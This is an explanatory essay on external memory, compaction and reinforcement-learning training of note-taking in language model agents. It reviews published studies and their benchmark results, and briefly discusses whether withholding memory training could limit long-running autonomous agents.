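# Note-taking and memory management as a trainable skill of AI agents

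## What external memory is for a language model agent, and what could be withheld

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, taking it and reading the result. The model carries nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a stateless function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible continuation. Anything the model needs to take into account must therefore be in its context window, the text it can attend to at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text roughly four characters long. The guide puts GPT-4o's window at 128,000 tokens and a 500,000-word book at about 670,000 tokens. An agent that works for days and keeps every tool output and all its reasoning runs out of space in its window.

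*MarkovSim* (2026) lists four common remedies for a full context window: cutting off the oldest text, replacing it with a summary, splitting the task among several agents that each have their own window, or writing information to storage outside the window and reading it back later. The last of these is external memory, which is usually a set of text files or a database.

A longer window only postpones the problem. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models gradually become less accurate at recalling what is in the window as the number of tokens grows. An agent also has to decide what to keep. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that tests of long windows measure only whether a model can read text it is given, not whether an agent made that decision correctly.

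Agents also work in sessions, which are continuous runs that each begin with an empty context window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a debugging assistant that comes back on Monday and retries the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday.

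### A location seen at step 50

In *AutoMem*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built game-playing agents around Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download. In one of their baselines, the model saw only its last 16 steps. Suppose an agent with that window is playing Crafter, a survival game on a two-dimensional map, and at step 50 it passes an iron deposit that it cannot mine yet. The observation drops out of the window at step 66, and from then on nothing in the agent's input mentions the iron. At step 800 the agent has the right tool and needs iron, but it sees only steps 785 to 800. It can wander until it finds some, without being able to tell whether it has already searched the same area.

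An agent with a file can write "iron at (12, 40)" at step 50. At step 800 it searches the file for "iron", the line comes back into the context window, and the agent walks there. This takes little compute, but it depends on several things. The agent had to record a fact it had no use for yet. The line had to survive 750 steps of later edits. And at step 800 the agent had to search, although nothing in view hinted that there was anything to find. Wu and colleagues use the same interval to explain why memory mistakes are hard to trace. If the agent doesn't record a coordinate at step 50, the omission may do no visible harm until step 800, when the agent gets lost.

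ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official test setup dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters and discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those rules, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and because both settings changed at once, the two scores don't show how much each change contributed.

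### The loop

Let $o_t$ be the observation at step $t$ (what the game or the tools return), $a_t$ the action, $m_t$ the contents of external memory, $c_t$ the context and $\theta$ the model's weights. Then:

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

$$c_t = [\,\text{last } k \text{ steps},\; R(m_t, o_t)\,]$$

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t)$$

$U$ updates the memory from the last action and its result. $R$ retrieves text from the memory, and the context contains that text and the most recent $k$ steps. Given that context, the model $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the agent takes one. In the Crafter example, $k$ is 16, and the outcome depends on whether $R$ returns the line about the iron at step 800.

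Du writes almost the same loop. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides $U$ into two operations, one that forms candidate notes and one that merges them into the existing store. In both accounts, $U$ can summarise, remove duplicates, settle contradictions and delete, as well as append. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps, because what the agent writes affects what it later does and writes. Du takes a standard for good memory from decision theory, which is that the notes should be a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that the agent could choose as well from the notes as from the full record. The notes can therefore leave out anything that has no bearing on later choices, though the agent has to guess what those choices will be when it writes the notes.

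The weights $\theta$ appear only in the third line, but in many agents the model issues the writes and searches as actions, so $U$ and $R$ also depend on $\theta$. Du sorts systems by what controls memory. Under heuristic control, fixed rules determine what is stored and retrieved, such as summarising every so many turns or returning the most similar records. Under prompted control, the model calls memory operations as tools and follows instructions about them. Under learned control, developers have trained the model on those operations, for instance by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's actions more likely when they led to higher reward.

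### Storage, harness and competence

When an agent fails because it lacks a fact it once saw, the fault can lie in the storage, the rules around it, or the model. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a file-based memory for its Claude models, shows the boundaries between these three.

The application's developer controls the storage for Claude's notes. Claude can request six operations (view, create, replace text, insert, delete, rename), and the developer's code carries them out. If that code presents an empty directory next time, Claude no longer has its notes, however good they were. The storage and the operations for reading and writing it make up the memory infrastructure.

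When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic's interface automatically adds rules to the prompt that instruct the model to view the memory directory before doing anything else, record its progress, and assume that the window "might be reset at any moment". These rules are part of the harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. The harness is the code and prompts around a model that run its tools, manage its context and set the rules for its memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Storage has no separate term in that formula, but it should have one because a developer can remove storage and leave the rest of the harness running.

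Even with the directory and the instruction, a model needs memory competence to write down the right things. Memory competence is the ability, held in the model's weights, to decide what to record, how to organise it, and when to consult, distrust or delete it. Memory training is any training whose reward or examples depend on how the model writes or uses external memory or its own summaries.

A harness can make up for a skill the model lacks. In NetHack, a dungeon game whose episodes run to tens of thousands of steps, Wu and colleagues' initial agent appended each entry to its map file, which filled with thousands of duplicate coordinates. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the agent's full logs and rewrote its harness, adding an operation that keeps a single entry for each coordinate and having code maintain the inventory file automatically. With these and related changes, the agent's memory grew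 by 6 characters a step instead of 138. The model's weights had not changed, so it was no better at keeping a map tidy, but code now handled the duplicates. Wu and colleagues call what the harness provides "structure" and the model's own skill "proficiency". Such structure can outlive its usefulness, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cautions that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which go stale as models improve.

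Conversely, a gain that seems to come from the harness may owe something to training. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so the settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score were the ones it was trained with. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports a similar gap for a newer model at its highest reasoning effort, on a private set of games. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to choose which notes to carry forward, and 98.6% in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning state and summarised long conversations. Poor note-taking may not account for the whole difference, because the second setup also gives the model its earlier reasoning, which even careful notes would contain only in part.

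### The decisions that make up competence

An agent can handle some memory decisions well and others badly. At least five are worth telling apart.

When an agent decides what to write to memory, it can leave out something important. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of agents that remember both text and images, sorts errors by the stage at which they begin and includes omission among the writing-stage errors. A game agent that logs the wood it has gathered but not the iron makes this error.

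The form of a memory affects how useful it is. The NetHack map held the useful entries but made them hard to find. Form can also ruin a single record, as when an order number loses a digit and becomes useless. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) has a category for long or structured values that lose characters or get cut short.

An agent with external memory has to decide when to search it and what to search for. *MemFail* (2026) describes a memory system that had been given the fact that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved a vaguer record about "certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection, and the model answered "maybe". The right answer was no, and the store contained enough information to work it out. An agent that writes its own search queries can also retrieve the wrong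 records. It can also fail to search at all. On NetHack, the untrained model in *AutoMem* made 4.66 writes for every search while it was logging, so it mostly added notes without checking what was already there.

An agent must decide which notes to rely on. Suppose it mined the iron at step 300 but never updated its note of where the iron was. If it follows that note at step 800, it walks across the map to an empty tile, which illustrates Du's remark that stale recall can be worse than none. Agents also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good note they have retrieved. *Mem2ActBench* calls this "retrieved-but-unused" and found that it accounts for a larger share of failures as memory systems get stronger, though failing to retrieve the evidence remained the largest category.

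An agent has to decide what to delete or replace in its memory. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter version kept the fact.

A bad write and a bad deletion can look identical from outside, because both show up only when the agent needs the information. A final score can show that memory helped, but not which decision was at fault. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) answers each question twice, with and without the retrieved notes, and checks whether the notes were relevant. This separates cases where the search missed the right note from cases where the model had the note and misused it.

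### Compaction, learning in context, and changes to the weights

Compaction is the technique closest to external memory. When a conversation nears the context window's limit, the harness has the model summarise it and starts a new window from the summary. *Context as an Environment* (2026) writes compaction as $c_{t+1} = \phi(c_t, e_t)$ and external memory as $V_t = \psi(V_{t-1}, e_t)$, where $c$ is the context, $V$ is a separate store and $e_t$ is the latest event. Compaction rewrites the context itself, so the agent loses what the summary leaves out, whereas the external store stays as it is when the context shrinks. Both methods involve choosing what to keep before anyone knows what the task will require.

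Repeated compaction loses rare details. In a hypothetical example from Du, an agent has 50 interactions a day, and its history has gone through three rounds of summary by the end of a week. An instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly", may survive the first round but be gone by the third. This kind of loss is why Anthropic suggests combining compaction, which keeps the context small, with memory files, which hold whatever must survive compaction. Writing a good summary takes much the same judgement as writing a good note, so memory training includes training on summaries.

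A model can also learn within a context. After seeing three examples of a rule in its window, it can often apply the rule to a fourth case, but it loses the rule when the window clears unless the agent wrote it down. Hu and colleagues count examples in a prompt as a form of memory, but in the narrower sense, external memory is text stored outside the window.

Changes to the weights last longer and reach every later session. Training can store facts in the weights, which Hu and colleagues call parametric memory, whereas writing a note leaves the weights unchanged. The skill of managing memory is also in the weights, which makes it easy to confuse with the contents of the notes. *AutoMem* shows the difference. Wu and colleagues trained the model's memory handling with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every episode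 began with fresh files and a newly generated world, so no map from an earlier episode could help. Training could pass on only a way of handling notes and perhaps some general knowledge of the game.

### The two questions

The first question is whether a model has to be trained to use notes reliably, or whether a capable model can do so once it has storage, clear instructions and a good harness. The second is whether withholding that training would limit a model more than withholding storage. In the loop, withholding storage empties $m$, so $R$ returns nothing regardless of the weights, while withholding memory training leaves $m$ in place and restricts how developers obtain $\theta$.

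Withholding memory training takes little away if capable models already keep good notes without it. But if they keep bad notes and rely on them, an untrained model with a full directory might do worse than a trained model with no directory. "Limit more" could also mean either that a restriction lowers performance more while it is in place or that it is harder to undo, and a restriction could do one without the other.

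The question of what could be withheld comes up because some people want models that reason well but cannot pursue long tasks alone. When a model solves a hard problem within one context window, a person reads the answer and decides what happens next. If it can carry a plan through weeks of work, people have fewer chances to decide, and there is more time for something to go wrong before anybody notices. Long tasks don't fit in the window, so one way to prevent them is to limit memory, and proposals differ on whether to restrict the storage or the skill of using it. Wu and colleagues, who had a different aim, observe that better memory handling makes long-running agents practical with smaller models. They count that as a gain in access for open-weight models. Someone who hopes to keep long-running agents rare would have reason to worry about memory training in particular.

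## The case that reliable memory use has to be trained, and how it is trained

Researchers who train models to manage memory treat this as a skill that takes practice. Wu and colleagues borrow the psychological term metamemory, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own memory. They credit John Flavell with introducing the idea in 1979 and Thomas Nelson with formalising it in 1990 as a loop in which one level of the mind monitors and controls another. A student who senses that she will forget a formula and copies it onto a card is using metamemory. People get better at this with practice, and Wu and colleagues expect language models to do so too.

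The analogy is only suggestive. A person learns to keep notes partly by forgetting things and suffering the consequences, but a language model has read more advice on note-taking than anyone could in a lifetime and might have learned the skill that way. The case for training has to explain why that reading, plus clear instructions, would not be enough.

### Why instructions might not be enough

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) claims that language models "lack the inherent ability" to decide what to store, how to structure it and when to update it, and that even GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, had trouble choosing the right memory tool. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and, in a later session, another named Scout. An untrained model thinks the second statement contradicts the first, so it deletes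 the entry about Buddy and adds one about Scout. After training, the model rewrites the original entry to name both dogs.

Deleting Buddy causes an error only when somebody asks how many dogs the user has, perhaps weeks later and in a different context window. The model then finds one dog in the store and answers "one", with nothing in the window to indicate a second. In a long game, the delay can be hundreds of steps, as with the iron in the Crafter example. A model that is only instructed to keep accurate notes has no way to find out that it has failed. Training corrects this by making the model less likely to repeat a deletion that led to a wrong answer.

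Delayed consequences don't quite rule out prompting as a fix. A developer can read the logs, find the deletion and add a rule that a second pet does not replace the first. Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same when it rewrote the NetHack agent's harness. But somebody has to trace each failure to its source, and a written rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Delayed consequences do mean that the correction has to come from outside the run in which the mistake happened, and training is one way to supply it.

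Models may also need training in memory use because their pretraining text seldom shows someone leaving notes for a reader who remembers nothing, and even more rarely shows how that reader fared. Most writers address readers who will have the whole text in front of them. Handover notes and laboratory notebooks come close to the missing examples, but they don't record which entries turned out to matter. This argument is more a conjecture than a finding, and it is unclear how much the shortage hurts, since models do many things well that their pretraining text seldom shows.

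Most of this research uses RL because training examples are scarce. Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to label every memory operation as right or wrong, and Wang and colleagues think no existing model is reliable enough to produce examples for other models to copy. RL needs only a way to score the final result.

The approach is older than language models. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) gave a reinforcement learner a set of memory bits that it read with each observation. They point out that, with enough bits, an agent that reacts only to its current input can behave optimally even when it sees only part of its surroundings. *The act of remembering* (2020) also gave its learner extra actions for writing to the memory, so that one learner decided both what to do and what to remember. Its external memories outperformed LSTMs, which are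 neural networks with a built-in memory, and were faster to train.

### How a final score reaches an early note

RL deals with the delay by having the model attempt a task many times and comparing how the attempts turn out. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Most of the systems described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, in which the model makes $G$ rollouts of the same task and the training code measures each against the others. If $r_i$ is the final reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

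$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The training code assigns $A_i$ to every token the model wrote during rollout $i$, including its notes. It then adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent plays the same Crafter world four times and earns a reward of 1 if it ends up with an iron tool.

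| Rollout | Note about the iron at step 50 | Search at step 800 | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B | yes | no | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | no | no | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Training raises the probability of A's note with a weight of 1.73 and lowers the probability of B's identical note with a weight of 0.58, so the note becomes more likely overall. The search at step 800 happened only in the successful rollout, so it is reinforced with the full weight of 1.73. A reward at the end therefore changes what the model does at step 50, even though nobody marked the note as good.

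Every choice in a rollout gets the same credit, so if A also wrote a useless note about a tree, that note gets 1.73 as well. Useless notes should appear about as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones, so over many groups their credits roughly cancel, while the credits for useful notes add up. Longer episodes contain more irrelevant choices, so it takes more rollouts to separate the useful choices from the irrelevant ones. If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can learn this way.

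A typical version of the method maximises the average, over all steps, of

$$\rho_t A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is what the model could see at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it wrote. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of $a_t$ given $s_t$ under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollouts. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

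Memory complicates training because a single rollout can spread over many context windows, with the note in one and the answer in another, so the training code has to carry the advantage across them. The long delay between writing a note and using it is a reason to train memory use, but it also weakens the training signal. *RECAP* (2026), which deals with compaction, points out that a final reward supervises a summary only indirectly, since the summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries. It proposes also scoring each compaction directly.

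### Keeping one page of notes while reading

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read documents far longer than its context window. The model reads a document in 5,000-token pieces. With each piece, it also sees the question and its current memory of about 1,000 tokens, and it writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last piece, it answers using only the question and the memory.

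The base models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the training questions came from HotpotQA, in which an answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The relevant articles were mixed with others to make a set of roughly 200. Yu and colleagues first removed the questions that a model could answer without any text, which were about half. They used groups of 16 rollouts and subtracted the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Every context window in a rollout received the same advantage.

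The trained 7-billion-parameter model answered 81% of test questions correctly when the documents were 7,000 tokens long and 72% when they were 3.5 million tokens long, though no training document had exceeded 60,000 tokens. The original model, reading the text directly, fell from 52% at 7,000 tokens to 2% at 896,000. But its context window holds only 128,000 tokens, so most of the document did not fit at that length, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training.

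The untrained model with the same memory procedure is a fairer baseline. It beat the original model on these documents, but its accuracy still dropped substantially as they got longer. On LongBench-QA, a collection of shorter and denser documents, the procedure without training raised scores only slightly and sometimes lowered them. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 on that collection, compared with 34.7 for the original.

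Search without any memory training came close to the trained model at 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues gave the untrained model the eight passages that best matched each question. It scored 78% at 7,000 tokens and 65% at 3.5 million, against 80% and 71% for the trained model, and search was slightly ahead at 224,000 tokens. On LongBench-QA, the published averages are 39.4 for the best search setup and 51.0 for the trained model. However, the search averages appear to divide the sum of five scores by six, and dividing by five gives 47.3. Memory training made a much larger difference for the 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 48.2 with training and 36.7 with search after the same correction.

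The trained model still lost facts it needed. In one failure that Yu and colleagues traced, the model had to find where a singer's former employer had its headquarters. By the 60th piece of the document, it had filled its memory with irrelevant entries. At piece 289 it identified the crucial fact and added it to the end of its notes, where the length limit cut it off one step later. At piece 317 the model tidied its memory, which made room for the second fact it needed, but the first was already gone and it answered wrongly.

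### Editing a store of facts

A memory that the model rewrites in full can hold only a limited amount. Memory-R1 and Mem-α instead train a model to edit separate entries in a collection that can grow.

In Memory-R1, a language model extracts facts from each turn of a conversation, and a memory manager then chooses whether to add the fact, update or delete an existing entry, or do nothing. For each question, a search retrieves up to 60 entries, and an answering model picks out the relevant ones and replies. Yan and colleagues trained both the manager and the answering model, using LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as base models. They kept the answering model fixed while training the manager, so that a change in the reward could only come from a change in the stored memories. The reward depended on whether the answer exactly matched the correct one.

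Yan and colleagues trained their system on only 152 questions about one long conversation and tested it on 1,307 questions about eight others. With the LLaMA model, the trained system scored 48% higher than Mem0, in relative terms, on word overlap with the correct answers, and 37% higher when another language model graded the answers. Mem0 is close to an untrained version of the system, since its model chooses among the same four operations by following instructions, and it also retrieves up to 60 entries. But Yan and colleagues trained the answering model too, so some of the gain comes from better use of the entries rather than from a better store.

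The model probably learned little that was new from 152 questions. More likely, it became more consistent in applying judgement it already had. If so, that would affect how much training it would take to restore the skill in a model that somebody had kept from learning it. The training and test conversations also came from the same benchmark, which Wang and colleagues note makes the task easier.

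Mem-α isolates the writing of notes more cleanly. Its model, Qwen3-4B, reads a history in pieces and inserts, updates or deletes entries in a three-part memory, which holds a summary of at most 512 tokens, a list of facts and a list of dated events. A fixed search program and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, then answer questions from the memory, and neither of them changes during training. The reward for the edits at step $t$ is

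$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}$$

where $r_1$ measures the accuracy of the final answers and $r_{2,t}$ is the share of the step's edits that ran without error. The term $r_3$ rewards a memory that is short relative to the source, and $r_{4,t}$ is the share of edits that Qwen3-32B judged to be sound. The final answers therefore supply a delayed signal, while $r_{2,t}$ and $r_{4,t}$ grade each step separately.

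On the validation tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.389 with this memory before training and 0.642 after it. Searching the raw text without notes scored 0.567, so the untrained model's notes were worse than having none. Those notes were half as long as the trained model's, which suggests the untrained model left too much out. The untrained gpt-4.1-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, scored 0.517 with the same memory, but it beat the trained model at summarising books.

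Part of the gain depended on grading the edits themselves. When Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, which removed Qwen3-32B's verdicts from the reward, the trained score fell from 0.642 to 0.543. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.4, which rewarded short memories more heavily, lowered the score to 0.509. They also got worse results with the larger Qwen3-8B as the base model.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on histories of at most 30,000 tokens and tested it on histories of up to 474,000. It averaged 0.592 on these tests, compared with 0.502 for searching the raw text. On the longest task, its memory reached 323,000 tokens, about two thirds the length of the source. This preserved the information, but it was closer to copying the source than to selecting what to keep from it.

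Two systems that keep a single short text scored poorly on the same tests. MemAgent averaged 0.198, and MEM1, another RL-trained system that maintains one paragraph of memory, averaged 0.071. Wang and colleagues, who ran these rival systems themselves, attribute the low scores to the memory format. The timing of the question probably matters too. MemAgent learned to take notes with the question in view, but in these tests the question came only after the reading. Choosing what to keep is harder without knowing the question, and training with the question in view may not teach that skill.

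### From answering questions to acting

An agent that acts must manage its context window as well as its store. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the MemAgent team, trained a single model to do both. Their system, AgeMem, has six tools. Three add, update and delete entries in the store, and the others retrieve entries into the context window, summarise part of the window and filter irrelevant text out of it.

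Each training rollout has three stages. In the first, the model sees useful information in casual conversation and can store it. The training code then clears the context window but keeps the store. In the second stage, the model receives distracting messages. In the third, it receives a question and can find the earlier information only in its store. The training code assigns the final advantage to every step of all three stages.

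Yu and colleagues trained only on HotpotQA and tested on four other benchmarks as well: household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), elementary science experiments (SciWorld), planning puzzles (PDDL) and navigation on a grid (BabyAI). The averages over all five were:

| Base model | No memory | Memory tools, untrained | Memory tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.05 | 33.43 | 41.96 |
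| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 43.97 | 45.59 | 54.31 |

For both models, training improved scores more than the tools alone did. Without training, the tools lowered scores on some tasks, at least for models of this size. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 on BabyAI without memory, 46.3 with the tools but no training, and 61.4 after training.

Oddly, Qwen3-4B improved by only one point on HotpotQA, the source of all its training questions, but by 15 points on BabyAI, a grid navigation task. If training had taught only memory management, the model should have improved most on the tasks where memory matters most, and grid navigation isn't obviously one of them. The model may also have learned general habits, such as issuing commands in the right format. A version trained on the same questions without memory tools would help separate these explanations, but the comparison of components doesn't include one.

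In another ablation, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with memory tools scored 45.4 on HotpotQA. Training it with a reward for the final answer alone raised the score to 50.9, so delayed credit was enough to improve the model. Adding rewards for good context and memory management raised the score further, to 54.4, just as grading memory directly helped in Mem-α.

Training also changed how often the model used each tool. Qwen2.5-7B added 1.64 entries per episode, up from 0.92, began to update and delete entries, and retrieved slightly less often. Yu and colleagues think the better-stocked store made repeated searches unnecessary. In AutoMem, by contrast, the trained model searched more per write. Good memory use evidently has no fixed ratio of writing to searching, so it is difficult to capture in a general instruction.

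### Summaries in coding work

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest models and the most practical tasks in this group of studies. The researchers trained GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) to write and use summaries during programming tasks. Each time the model compacts its context, it continues from its summary and its two most recent turns. It can do this up to three times per task.

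An experiment before training tested how much the summaries mattered. GLM-4.7-Flash did all the programming, while different models wrote its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B.

The training method gives up group comparisons. Rollouts with several summaries take much longer than others, and a group has to wait for its slowest member. Li and colleagues use one rollout per task and train a second model, called a critic, to estimate from the current context how well the attempt will turn out. The advantage of a token then depends on how the outcome and the later estimates compare with the estimate at that point. Summaries divide a rollout into segments, and the final reward counts towards each of them.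 To keep an early summary from appearing as close to the outcome as the last line of code, the method shrinks its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\mathrm{loc}}_{s,i}$$

Here $A^{\mathrm{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ within segment $s$, $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a discount slightly below 1. For GLM-4.5-Air, leaving out the correction lowered the SWE-bench score from 66.4% to 63.0%, and a group-relative method reached only 61.8%.

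The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. "Ordinary RL" means training on the same kind of programming tasks in a single context window.

| | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, no summaries | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| Before RL, with summaries | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
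| Ordinary RL, no summaries | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary RL, summaries added at test time | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL with summaries, but no training on the summary text | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

CompactionRL scored 4.9 to 6.7 points higher than the same models with untrained summaries. Some of that gain came from practice at programming. Its lead over the better of the two ordinary RL results in each column is 2.6 to 3.9 points, which is a better estimate of what memory training added. The SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks, so one task changes a score by half a point.

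In the version in the fifth row, the model practised working from its own summaries, but training did not directly change how it wrote them. This produced most of the gain on SWE-bench but almost none on Terminal-Bench, where nearly all the improvement came from training the summary text itself.

Ordinary RL alone made GLM-4.7-Flash worse at working with summaries, lowering the share of SWE-bench tasks it solved with them from 50.5% to 48.2%. GLM-4.5-Air improved, so the decline is not universal. Still, it raises the possibility that a developer who withheld memory training but kept training a model on short tasks could leave it less able to work across context windows than before.

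The trained summaries grew longer and more detailed, whereas summaries became shorter over time when Li and colleagues excluded the summary text from training. In one example, a model trained with ordinary RL wrote a summary that described an old database failure as current, although a later test run had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. Across 79 tasks, Claude Opus 5 rated CompactionRL's summaries at 3.52 out of 5 on average, against 3.30 for the ordinary RL model's. The difference is small, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

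### The objection from small models and simple tasks

Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, trained to answer questions about text. Training might help these models because small models follow complicated instructions badly, in which case larger models might not need it. Question answering is also a narrow test, because the model usually needs to remember facts that were stated outright. An agent in the middle of a project has to notice that a failed command or an odd file will matter later.

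Some results support the sceptical view that reliable memory use doesn't have to be trained. In Mem-α, replacing the untrained Qwen3-4B with the untrained gpt-4.1-mini gave about half the improvement that training did. On the benchmark used in the experiment with borrowed summaries, a better summariser helped nearly as much as training. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 55.5% of tasks when Qwen3.5-27B summarised for it, compared with 56.0% after CompactionRL. However, nobody outside its developer knows whether Qwen3.5-27B was itself trained to write such summaries.

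CompactionRL is the best evidence that larger models also benefit from memory training. It used real programming tasks and found gains of similar size at 30 and 106 billion parameters. If larger models needed the training less, the gain should have been smaller at 106 billion, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Li and colleagues also report that the method is now part of the RL training of GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. Its developers evidently thought memory training was worth doing at that scale, but the paper doesn't show how much the model gained because it includes no comparison with a GLM-5.2 trained without the method. AutoMem extends the evidence from question answering to long games, but it used a 32-billion-parameter model.

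It is hard to tell from outside whether the strongest models need training to use memory reliably. OpenAI trains its models on long conversations that it has summarised, so when a frontier model keeps good notes under simple instructions, the skill may come from memory training rather than from the instructions alone. A clean test would need a frontier model whose developer had left that training out.

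## The case that a capable model needs only good instructions and a good harness

The opposing view is that keeping notes is not a separate skill. A model that can summarise a contract can also summarise its last hundred steps, and one that can find a function in a large codebase can find a line in a directory of notes. When an agent with storage still loses track, people who hold this view suspect the design of the memory before the model. The harness may have made the model rewrite all its notes at once, or failed to put the right note in the context window when the model needed it. A developer can fix either problem without changing the model's weights.

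On this view, a model can also handle delayed consequences without training. Once a task ends, the model can read the log, work out what went wrong and write a rule that applies from the next task onwards, so no person has to trace each failure. People can read and edit the rule, and a developer can give it to a different model. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GEPA, a method in which a model improves a prompt by reflecting on logs, has beaten GRPO by up to 20% with as few as one thirty-fifth of the rollouts.

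### Notes that carry lessons from task to task

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, had a model answer a series of questions while keeping a single page of advice for later ones. For question $x_i$ and page $M_i$, the two steps are

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

$\mathrm{Gen}$ produces the answer $\tilde{y}_i$ and $\mathrm{Cur}$ revises the page. Both are the same model with different prompts. $\mathrm{Cur}$ is not given the correct answer, so the model has to judge whether its own solution is worth including on the page. A second version also retrieves the three most similar earlier questions, and revises the page before answering instead of afterwards.

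The most striking result was on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a minimal prompt and 19% with detailed instructions and an empty notes page. When it could use the page, it soon wrote a Python program that tried every combination, saved the program there, and solved 99% of the puzzles.

Instructions mattered more on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 6.7% of 133 past questions with the minimal prompt, 30.1% with detailed instructions and an empty page, and 40.6% with the better version of the page. The detailed instructions therefore produced about two thirds of the gain without any help from memory.

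Rewriting the page after every question risks losing its contents. Suzgun and colleagues saw models write that the previous content was "preserved" instead of copying it out, which removed it from the page. Zhang and colleagues recorded a worse case with the same method. In one step, the model cut the page from 18,282 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no page.

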